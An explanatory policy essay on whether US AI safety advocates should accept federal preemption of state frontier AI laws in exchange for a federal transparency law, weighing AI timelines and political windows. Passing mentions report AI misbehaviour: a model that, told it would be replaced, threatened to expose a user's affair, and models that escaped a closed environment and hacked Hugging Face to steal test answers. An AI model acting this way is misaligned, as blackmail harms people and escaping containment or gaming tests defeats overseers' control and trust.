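# How expectations of near-term transformative AI shape safety advocates' views on trading state AI laws for a federal transparency law

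## The proposed trade and what an AI timeline is

In the United States, both Congress and state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and so far the states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require companies training the most capable AI models to publish how they guard against disasters. By mid-2026, Congress had passed no such law. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House and independent policy writers have proposed that Congress block some state AI laws. Some of these proposals are trades in which the states would temporarily lose part of their power over AI and Congress would impose its own requirements on the largest developers.

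A preemption bargain trades state AI laws for a federal one, usually a frontier transparency law. Such a law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish how they assess and reduce severe risks. Most versions also require them to report serious incidents to the government. Statutes define frontier developers by computing power, revenue or spending. AI safety advocates, the people and organizations working to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, have split over whether to accept the bargain.

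### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace as much or as little as it likes, as long as it acts within its own powers.

Sometimes a federal law sets only a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, gives the Clean Air Act as an example in a report on AI preemption. The act sets baseline standards, and states may adopt stricter ones. A federal ceiling is a national rule that states may not exceed. For example, the Internet Tax Freedom Act bars states from taxing internet access, which in effect sets the ceiling at zero.

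That tax example also shows that Congress can set a ceiling without adding a federal rule, since it did not replace the state taxes on internet access with a federal one. A moratorium on state AI laws, which bans them for a set number of years, can likewise come with or without a federal rule. Most recent proposals also include a sunset, a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it.

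When two members of the House released a draft bill in June 2026, Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the floor that state laws now provide into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He was not using "floor" in the Clean Air Act sense, since no federal minimum existed for states to build on. But he was right about the ceiling, because states could not have required more of AI development than Congress did while the draft's block on state laws lasted.

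### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Two forecasters who both answer "2030" are predicting different things if one means a system that can do most office work and the other means a system that can run a research laboratory without people. Careful forecasters also give probabilities for several dates instead of a single year, such as a 50% chance by one date and a 10% chance by a much earlier one.

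The relevant milestone in the preemption debate is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy and society on at least the scale of an industrial revolution. People with short timelines expect it within a few years.

Few people in the debate state their estimate precisely enough to satisfy a forecaster. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, comes closer than most. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) says that AI might turn out to be a very big deal, with extremely serious consequences for national security, at some point in the next ten years and possibly within two. The range is hedged, and its milestone is a degree of consequence rather than a testable capability. But Bullock wants the federal government to start building expertise now because an agency cannot acquire it in days or months, and a real chance of the two-year case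 is enough to support that argument.

Timelines matter to preemption because most of the proposed blocks on state AI laws have a fixed length. A three-year block that took effect on January 1, 2027 would end on January 1, 2030. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 would expect it to arrive while the block and any accompanying federal duties were in force, whereas someone who expects it around 2045 would expect it long after the block had ended.

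### What the three state laws require

A bargain would most directly displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them side by side with the June 2026 draft and shows that the three laws closely resemble one another. All three concern models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses and the results of the risk assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents to the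 state, within 15 days in California (24 hours when people are in imminent danger) and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The laws address catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack with little human control, that could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The three state measures differ mostly in who checks what developers report about themselves. Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Earlier versions of the New York and California bills included outside evaluation, but legislators removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Both states now require a developer only to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's RAISE Act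 does not. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation in California and can reach $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. None of the three includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In June 2026 the Illinois bill was still waiting for the governor's signature, but by July Bullock was counting it among existing state laws.

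### Four offers

Between the summer of 2025 and June 2026, safety advocates' debate centered on four proposals. They differ in which state laws they would block, for how long, and, most of all, what they would offer in return.

| Offer | Date | How long it would block states | State laws it would block | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill | 2025; the Senate struck it 99–1 in July | Ten years, then five in a compromise version | Laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | None on frontier developers |
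| Dean Ball's proposal | Autumn 2025 | Three years | Laws aimed at AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates, mental health | Two permanent disclosure duties: the developer's approach to frontier safety, and its model specification |
| White House framework | March 2026 | No time limit | Laws that regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful use of AI, or penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models | No disclosure duty on severe risks; some child-protection duties on AI platforms |
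| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | June 4, 2026 | Three years | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, independent audits, whistleblower protection; also money for the federal testing body |

The moratorium was the bluntest of the four. It was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget package, and exempted mainly laws that apply to everyone and laws that make AI easier to build or use. Supporters of preemption often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent, but the Center for American Progress objected that the tax law dealt with one well-defined activity and the moratorium did not. Bullock says the states would have received "essentially nothing" in exchange. After the moratorium's 99–1 defeat, anyone who wanted preemption had to offer something in return.

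Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, did so a few months later in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He proposed a three-year "learning period" during which states could not enact laws targeting AI developers in his four areas. States could still regulate how therapists use AI or decide what their own agencies buy. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply to AI, as would the common law, the judge-made law under which people sue for harm.

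Ball's proposal has two disclosure duties with different triggers. A company that spends enough on AI research would have to publish how it evaluates and reduces frontier risks. A company with enough monthly users would have to publish its model specification, a document describing how it intends its models to behave, with an annex on what it changes for children. Ball ties the safety duty to spending because a threshold based on users would miss companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence. The duties would remain after the learning period lapses after three years. None of the other three offers has disclosure duties that would outlast its block on the states, but Ball's duties are lighter than those in the June draft and include no audit.

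The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations to Congress rather than a bill, takes the opposite approach. It recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, with no end date, on the ground that development is inherently interstate and touches foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. For severe risks, the framework recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and that they plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. It would not require developers to publish or report anything about those risks, and it advises against creating any new federal body to make AI rules. Its strictest proposals for companies concern children, and include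 age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment that had not been formally introduced. In a joint op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI risks do not stop at state lines and that protection should not depend on where people live. Bullock reports that Trahan came to the bill after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, which had hacking abilities that no earlier model had shown.

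The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the federal half of the trade. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, follow and publish a safety framework. They and somewhat smaller frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed outside body that audits whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Employees who report violations of federal AI law would be protected from retaliation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, would license the auditors and receive their reports. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress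 would still have to appropriate the money.

It is harder to say what the states would give up. Trahan's staff described California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws as "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. A fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) adds California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft does not affect general laws or any law about what happens once a model is deployed (released for others to use).

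Development and deployment are difficult to separate because a company can often comply with a rule about a released product only by changing how it trained the product. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the split has some intuitive appeal but would threaten a wide range of state protections. Bullock reaches a similar view from case law. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to guess at its scope, and he expects them to look at a law's effect more than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations, which federal law barred states from doing. By that reasoning, he thinks the draft would almost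 certainly void parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws as well, and might void state laws on child safety in chatbots. He also says most safety advocates would probably drop their opposition if the block clearly covered only the three frontier laws.

### When the block and the duties would begin

The official summary of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* mentions that the block on states would expire after three years. It leaves out that, under the bill text, most of the federal duties would expire on the same day and some would start much later than the block.

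| Provision | Starts | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Block on state laws regulating AI development | On enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Transparency report with each new model | On enactment | Three years after enactment |
| CAISI's new legal footing | Within 60 days | Three years after enactment |
| Channel for reporting incidents to CAISI | Within 180 days | Three years after enactment |
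| Published safety framework | Within one year | Three years after enactment |
| Independent audits, then every six months | Within one year | Three years after enactment |
| Whistleblower protection | On enactment | No expiry date |

The block forbids states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" the laws it covers, so the framework requirements in SB 53 and the two similar state laws would lose their force as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal framework requirement could take effect as much as a year later, and until then no government could compel a large developer to publish a safety framework. The practical loss might be small, since Ball observes that most frontier developers already write such documents. The block would last three years, and a developer that waited for each deadline would be subject to the framework and audit requirements for two of them.

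Audits depend on the longest chain of steps. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to set up the new CAISI and three months after that to appoint a director. The director would then have roughly seven months before the audit deadline to write rules for auditors, with the public notice and comment that federal rulemaking normally requires, and to license the first of them. The program ends on a fixed date, so any delay in these steps would shorten it. Reporting of incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury would not have to wait for CAISI, because the text requires these reports to go to law enforcement within 24 hours, although the summary describes them as going to CAISI.

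Three years after enactment, the draft's block on state laws, its transparency duties and its audits would all expire, leaving little of the federal law beyond the whistleblower section. Each has its own sunset clause, so a later Congress could renew any one without the others. It could renew the transparency duties and let the states regulate again, which is close to Ball's design, or renew the block and let the duties lapse.

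Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because of what it would take from the states. In July 2026 the sponsors followed it with a more targeted bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presented as a response to comments on the draft. Advocates who expect transformative AI within a few years agree that very little time remains to put binding rules on the companies building it. Some conclude that Congress should pass a federal law now and accept a block on state action in return, while others conclude that the states most need to be free to act during these years.

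## The argument that little time means taking a federal law now

Most of the public case for accepting a bargain comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He made it in autumn 2025 in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, a week after Ball published his proposal, and has returned to the subject several times since. Leicht shares many of the safety advocates' aims but disagrees with their political tactics. He broadly agreed with Ball's plan but wanted Congress to ask more of developers.

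Joined to Bullock's reasoning about federal agencies, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI with very serious consequences for national security may arrive within a few years.
2. If it does, the federal government will have to deal with it, and will need skilled staff, working procedures and legal powers already in place.
3. Agencies take a long time to acquire these things, and states that enforce their own laws do not acquire them on Washington's behalf.
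4. A modest federal law that Congress passes now is therefore worth more than a better one that it passes after the dangerous systems arrive.

Bullock accepts the argument's premises but not its conclusion, and he credits Leicht with the point about federal capacity. Leicht adds a political premise, that the better law may never pass.

### Why federal capacity takes time to build

Bullock favors federal action for both constitutional and practical reasons. He argues that only the federal government can realistically run complex, high-stakes national security projects, and that it has far more regulatory expertise than any state. His example is the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315, which tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and be competent but gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Because AI companies hire and pay their own auditors, Bullock expects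 auditors to compete for business by causing as little trouble as possible, until only the risk of a lawsuit discourages a company from hiring one that approves everything. Under the June draft, CAISI could write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, set minimum requirements for audits and revoke an auditor's license.

Published safety frameworks have a similar weakness. According to Bullock, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare, general description of its practices, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for these documents.

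A government also has to do this work before it needs the results. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins describe Anthropic's Mythos model as in some ways an easy case. Software companies such as Mozilla used a private version to find and fix their own vulnerabilities, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Defenses against biological threats, such as vaccines, pathogen surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment, would take much longer to put in place. A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, so the government would need its tests ready before the release.

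The federal response to Mythos gave advocates of a deal their best evidence. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials lifted the restriction at the end of the month. Bullock objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and used powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company, though he takes no position on whether the order was wise. He expects more decisions like it without legislation.

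People outside the safety movement make the same complaint about capacity. *America is improvising its way through AI governance*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, warns that the federal government may not have the expertise to evaluate frontier risks quickly enough. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, calls for more resources for CAISI.

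The argument is weaker when it moves from the need for federal capacity to trading away state laws for it, because Congress can pay for expertise without preempting those laws. By July 2026 the House Science Committee had approved, 29 to 0, a separate Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, that would give CAISI $20 million a year for five years. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the Canary Institute's review of the June draft, describes H.R. 9363 as a voluntary reporting scheme whose director could neither write rules nor enforce them. The June draft would authorize five times as much per year and add compulsory reports, licensed auditors and fines.

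Leicht and Phillips-Robins themselves want the administration to enlarge CAISI's team without waiting for Congress. The need for expertise is therefore a good reason to fund CAISI, but it is a reason to block state laws only if Congress will not grant the compulsory powers otherwise.

Those powers would also help only if the Commerce Department were willing to use them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock replies that a statute would still leave the executive branch better equipped to act when it does take the risks seriously. That is a fair answer if this happens within three years, because CAISI's new powers under the draft would expire after that.

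### The political clock

Leicht's case for a deal involves two timelines. The first is how long it will be until AI becomes transformative. The second is how long safety advocates have before AI becomes a mass political issue in which their concerns count for little. Most of his case depends on the second.

Leicht argues that public alarm about AI hurts safety advocates because the public worries about different things. Voters notice AI when it threatens their jobs or harms children, and politicians respond to those fears. Hardly any voters think about how developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. As AI becomes a bigger political issue, safety advocates gain ground on the "accelerationists", who want AI developed quickly and with little regulation, but the dispute between the two camps becomes a small part of AI politics.

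Leicht thinks the moratorium's defeat in 2025 led safety advocates to overestimate their strength. Child safety groups and labor unions joined them because the ten-year ban threatened laws that each group wanted. Those allies have little reason to fight for a rule on frontier models. Safety advocates might attach such a rule to a child safety bill, but he expects negotiators to cut it as soon as it gets in the way, because no other group in the negotiations would give anything up to keep it.

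Leicht thought money would make this worse. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with $100 million. He thought it could not stop a popular child safety bill but could get the frontier AI provisions removed from one. He also expected it to scare congressional offices out of talking to safety groups.

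The results so far are mixed. Safety donors soon formed their own super PAC, and the two sides fought in a New York House primary, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Bores lost despite $19 million in support. Leicht judges that the fight raised Bores's profile but achieved little else, and that spending on this scale is driving candidates in both parties away from AI policy. He had predicted that safety groups would lose access to politicians, but in 2026 he describes something closer to politicians avoiding both sides.

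The deal Leicht proposed in 2025 followed from this forecast. Both camps would compromise while they still dominated the debate. The safety rules would be narrow and strong, and the block on state laws would be selective but reach beyond frontier safety. Leicht thought writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, because safety advocates already had it and saw little danger of losing it. He thought they would need at least light-touch testing before release or some regulation of the companies themselves. The June 2026 draft contains no testing requirement, but it adds the audits and the funding for CAISI, and Leicht says he liked it.

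### January 2027

Leicht brings up the pace of AI progress once in the 2025 essay. Some advocates wanted to wait for the November 2026 midterms, hoping for a friendlier Congress. Leicht answered that the new Congress would not take office until January 3, 2027, which was a long way off measured in computing power, model generations or progress toward the automated software engineering that safety advocates dread. He considered it more important that AI would be more politicized by then. A few weeks later, as the White House and Congress fought over a new attempt at preemption, Leicht asked in *The Night Before Preemption* which side delay would help, and discussed only political timing.

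His passing remark about capabilities has held up well. Anthropic announced Mythos nine months before the new Congress was due to begin. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. By then Congress had still not passed a frontier AI safety law.

The political forecast has needed more revision, and Leicht revised it himself. In the autumn of 2025, he expected the openings for frontier policy to shrink after the midterms. In early 2026, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he expected a brief opening shortly after the new Congress took office, because far fewer lawmakers would be content to do nothing. He expected it to close when the presidential primaries got going, around late 2027. January 2027 had changed from the date after which a deal would be harder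 to the date when one might first be possible. He also wrote that Democrats could probably get any law on offer in early 2026 from the next Congress too, on better terms.

He still expected a short window in which a stand-alone frontier bill would do badly. But he had moved his estimate of the best moment by more than a year within a few months, so his forecast is a weak reason to take whatever is on offer now.

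A stronger part of the political argument does not depend on knowing when the window for a federal law will close. Delay helps advocates block a bad bill, but it does little to get a good one passed, because most of the coalition blocking preemption has no interest in frontier rules. Leicht concluded in late 2025 that safety advocates might do well to accept "a pyrrhic victory over adjournment", and that reasoning still applied a year later.

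### What each clock supports

Someone can believe in either clock without the other, and the conclusions that follow are different.

| Conclusion | Requires short AI timelines? | Requires a closing political window? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies should start building expertise now | Yes, or at least a real chance of transformative AI within about ten years | No |
| A later Congress will offer safety advocates worse terms | No | Yes |
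| A modest law soon is worth more than a strong law some years later | Yes | No |
| A chance missed now may not come back in time | Yes | Yes |
| The block on state laws is a price worth paying | Neither clock settles it | Neither clock settles it |

An advocate who expects transformative AI around 2045 but finds Leicht persuasive about politics has a reason to prefer a deal this year to one next year. The reason isn't pressing, since political openings recur and there would be time for several more. Another advocate might expect transformative AI in 2028 but think Leicht is wrong about politics and that public concern will steadily improve the terms. This person might still take a modest law now, because an excellent law in 2030 would come too late. The bargain looks most urgent to someone who both expects transformative AI soon and agrees with Leicht about politics.

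Very short timelines weaken the argument, however. If transformative AI were a year away, the June draft's audits might only just have begun when it arrived, and CAISI would still be hiring. The capacity argument is strongest for someone who expects transformative AI in perhaps three to ten years, because a new agency would have time to learn its job but should start soon. The draft's duties, though, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

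### Who else makes the argument in public

Few safety advocates have argued publicly that short timelines are a reason to accept preemption. Bullock comes closest, but he wants the draft changed first. Two others welcomed the draft for reasons that don't depend on when transformative AI arrives. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of independent verification organizations, supported it for its audits in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, arguing that outsiders now depend almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. The Canary Institute's reviewer called it the best-drafted federal AI bill to date and liked the three-year expiry because Congress would then have audit reports and incident data when it renegotiated.

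The Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan group that campaigns for state and federal safety laws, wants Congress to act soon but is reluctant to trade state laws for a federal one. In August 2026, its senior policy manager called for federal action in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now*. But when the June draft came out, the group's Brendan Steinhauser had said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to the Canary Institute's review.

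Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has some of the shortest timelines of anyone in the debate, but his company treats rapid progress as a reason to demand more in return for preemption rather than accept a modest deal. He wrote in June 2026 that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends continued for another year or two, and that Congress can take several years to act. That month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that transparency alone was no longer sufficient, that AI risks could not wait for Washington, and that Congress should preempt state law only if it passed legislation at least as strong as the company's own framework.

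Some groups may support a deal without saying so publicly, because Leicht advised in a 2025 essay that all early progress toward one should happen in private. He warned that a group that negotiated openly and failed would lose standing with its allies, and that the other side might read its openness as desperation. He suggested that groups with strong ties to the wider coalition could express mild reservations in public while letting congressional offices know that they would not fight a deal. People outside those conversations can't know how many groups, if any, took this advice.

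### The charge of inconsistency

The prominent safety groups attacked the June draft. Leicht, in *The Flood* (July 2026), reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings and did not mention the draft's safety provisions, though he says its safety gains were unmistakably real. He attributes the hostility partly to a deliberate bet that "time is on [their] side". In his account, the groups believe state laws and growing public concern will keep improving the terms they are offered, so they try to defeat early deals.

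This is in effect a charge of inconsistency, that advocates who say time is short turned down real progress as though they had years to spare. In the same essay, Leicht writes that AI's takeoff "is happening now", and on that view waiting needs a great deal of justification.

He concedes to the people he is criticizing that neither the bet on time nor the broad alliance is unreasonable in itself, and that the bill was very likely never going to pass. So he cannot blame the campaign for the country's lack of a law. He thinks it damaged future bargaining, because a politician who cares about frontier safety and might accept a hard trade has now seen what happened to Trahan.

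The best reply is that urgency alone doesn't show that a federal law is worth the trade. If the next three years matter most, then both what the law adds and what it takes away during those years matter more.

Bullock's position shows that someone can consistently take the prospect of near-term transformative AI seriously and still oppose a particular federal law. In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Winter and Bullock argued that if transformative AI may come fairly soon, almost anything governments can do to improve the odds of a good outcome, even marginally, justifies its cost. Three months later, Bullock judged the June draft harmful on balance. His earlier claim covers measures that improve the odds, and he thinks the draft as written would worsen them. The draft would prevent states from passing stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Because Congress has a much harder time passing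 laws than the states do, the draft might also keep a 2026 standard in place long after the risks had outgrown it.

Critics also doubt that the gains are as large as Leicht suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* objects that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The Canary Institute's reviewer, who favors the draft, considered how it would have applied to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI would have had to send the government a confidential report within 15 days, but the draft would not have required it to stop using the models. OpenAI's voluntary announcement gave the public more information than the draft would have required. The reviewer also found no clause making the block on state laws depend on the disclosure duties, so the block could survive if a court struck down those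 duties as compelled speech.

The same charge can also be made against people who oppose state laws. While New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, an essay in Lawfare accused Ball and two legal scholars, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, of agreeing that catastrophic risks called for targeted rules and then opposing the actual bills. Anyone who thinks that urgency means taking the available law should have supported the RAISE Act, a state bill, for the same reason that Leicht supports a federal deal.

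An advocate could object to the June draft and still want a federal law soon, because its sponsors published it to collect objections and changed the terms within weeks. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act extended the transparency and incident-reporting duties to every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue.

These points show that safety advocates aren't contradicting themselves, but they don't answer Leicht's practical challenge. Refusing a deal helps only if something better follows in time, and an advocate who expects transformative AI in 2028 should be able to say what that would be. Bullock can, since he has named the amendment that he believes would satisfy most of the draft's safety critics. A group that rejects any preemption has a harder case to make, because it must expect either a stronger federal law very soon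 or state laws that protect people better than the federal duties would. A federal law looked doubtful in September 2026, when senators from the two parties disagreed over how far their own bill should go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. The case for refusing therefore depends heavily on what the states would do in the meantime.

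## The argument that little time means leaving states free to act

Dario Amodei made an early and much-quoted case for leaving states free to act, a year before Congress had a real bargain to offer. In a New York Times op-ed on June 5, 2025, while the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He believed that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that over ten years "all bets are off". The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quoted him as saying that a moratorium without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and no national policy would fill the gap.

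If AI had changed the world by mid-2027, the moratorium would have run for another eight years on terms Congress set before seeing the technology. Amodei illustrated how unsettled the risks were with a stress test from a few weeks earlier. After a user told Anthropic's newest model that a newer one would soon replace it, the model threatened to reveal the user's affair to his wife.

But Amodei was open to federal preemption if it came with a national transparency standard. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reported that he asked the White House and Congress for such a standard. It would require developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and to explain what they did about the results. He wrote that states should meanwhile keep their own laws narrow and focused on transparency, and that a national standard could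 then supersede them. The June 2026 draft offers roughly the same trade, with a time limit. In his op-ed, he argued against freezing state laws with nothing in return, so opponents of the draft needed further reasons to reject a freeze that comes with federal duties.

Salib (2025), a legal scholar skeptical of AI regulation in general, made another version of the argument the same month in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the Lawfare essay that defended New York's RAISE Act against Ball and others. The moratorium would last ten years, and Salib expected no federal safety law from President Trump, who would serve four years, or from Vice President Vance, who might serve eight after that. "Four years is an eternity in the world of AI", he wrote, since language models had gone from useless curiosities to elite programmers in that time.

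### From ten years to three

To accept this argument against the ten-year moratorium, a person only had to think that AI might become transformative before 2035 and that Congress would offer nothing in the meantime.

The same objection applied more strongly to the White House framework of March 2026, because its proposed block on state laws had no end date. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed parts of the framework, especially its protections against federal pressure on speech. But he concluded that he could not support even a strong version, because it would override state laws where they mattered most and replace them with essentially nothing. The framework would leave AI to existing agencies, sector by sector, and he thought this approach could not deal with superintelligence. He said an exemption for state laws on frontier risks might change his mind.

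The June 2026 draft was harder to reject on those grounds, since it would block state laws for three years and impose duties on developers. An opponent who argues that time is short now also has to believe that the most important years will fall within those three, and that states would use that time better than the federal government would use its new powers.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake", because state lawmakers had been the backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. His complaint that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling is more about the future than the present. A ceiling set at the level of today's state laws does little harm on the day it takes effect, but it does more each year if AI's risks grow and the ceiling stays where it is.

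Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more divided. He praised the draft for its bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He opposed its block on state laws because he thought states had already done far more than the draft would on child safety and consumer protection. His objection is that the trade gives up too much for what it gains, which would hold even if AI stopped improving.

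The fullest statement of this argument is Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders that is also reproduced in Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026). More than a hundred unions, children's charities, arts groups and campaign organizations signed it, including the Alliance for Secure AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation is not among the signers, but it ran its own campaign against the draft with several of them. The signers' main objection is that the draft would freeze state work for three years just when the technology is moving fastest. They asked for a strong federal floor, and for no ceiling during "the most consequential years this technology will ever have".

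They also argued that Congress could pass the draft's good parts on their merits, without blocking state laws in exchange. This assumes enough votes, which nobody has yet found. According to Bullock, Obernolte accepted the compulsory duties as his half of a compromise. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in the fall of 2025 would go further and require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. In Fortune the following August, Caleb Knapp, the Alliance's senior policy manager, still listed it among pending proposals.

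### The argument in steps

None of these opponents sets the argument out in order, but their points fit together:

1. Nobody yet knows which rules the most advanced AI will need.
2. People will find out as the systems improve, and much of that will happen during the three years of the block.
3. If transformative AI arrives soon, those three years may be the whole period in which the rules could make a difference.
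4. A sunset that falls after that period gives states their power back too late for it to protect anyone.

Bullock expects that as the risks become harder to deny, states will pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. He thinks the loss of those future laws is a far more important problem with the draft than any effect it would have on existing ones. He writes that California, New York and Illinois always meant their frontier laws to be a foundation for later ones.

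### Rules that nobody can write yet

The first step has good support from inside the industry. In the essay accompanying Anthropic's legislative proposals in June 2026, Amodei explained why the company had until then asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Laws written then might have required pointless work and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that a company that fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance is very likely to put 95% of its effort into items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

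If nobody knows what AI laws should require, that is a reason for caution about rules from any government, including the states. Opponents of preemption answer that this uncertainty is a reason to try several approaches at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes them as believing that AI's rapid pace makes policy experiments more valuable than uniformity.

Gabriel Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* makes the most direct case for leaving states free to act when time is short. Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues that AI is too big and too fast-moving for any single governing body, even an effective one. "Parallel beats serial", he writes, because independent bodies come up with independent ideas. He wants Congress to set minimum rules for the risks it is best placed to handle, such as threats to human survival and national security, and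 to let states go further. He says the right length of preemption is "zero years". He also doubts that the patchwork does much harm, since a law like SB 53 applies to a few of the best-funded companies in the world, and he has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation.

Weinberg cites Amodei's op-ed as making the same case, but this overstates what Amodei argued. Amodei wanted states to be free to act until a national standard existed, and accepted that the standard could then replace their laws.

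Members of the coalition also disagree about the main benefit of state laws. Weinberg values the variety among them, while the signers of the June letter defend them because they hardly differ, noting that legislators deliberately harmonized the few that have passed. Knapp likewise expects a handful of states to set a de facto national standard. On frontier safety, the signers' description fits better so far, because the three state laws differ mainly in Illinois's audit requirement.

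Still, building on one another's laws is a reasonable way for states to learn. Each state started from the previous one's text, and one went further. Because so few companies train frontier models, a better rule in one state can change what all those companies do. The draft would end this process with Illinois.

### Learning during the freeze

The second step has some support, because one of SB 53's main industry supporters soon thought the law insufficient. By Bullock's count, SB 53 had been in force for a little over five months when he assessed the June draft. Anthropic had backed the law on the ground that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In June its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules.

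Mythos changed his mind, and no legislature could have planned for it. Anyone who expects more surprises like it should expect more moments when a rule suddenly becomes possible to write and popular enough to pass. For three years under the draft, state lawmakers could not use those moments to pass rules on how companies train and test models.

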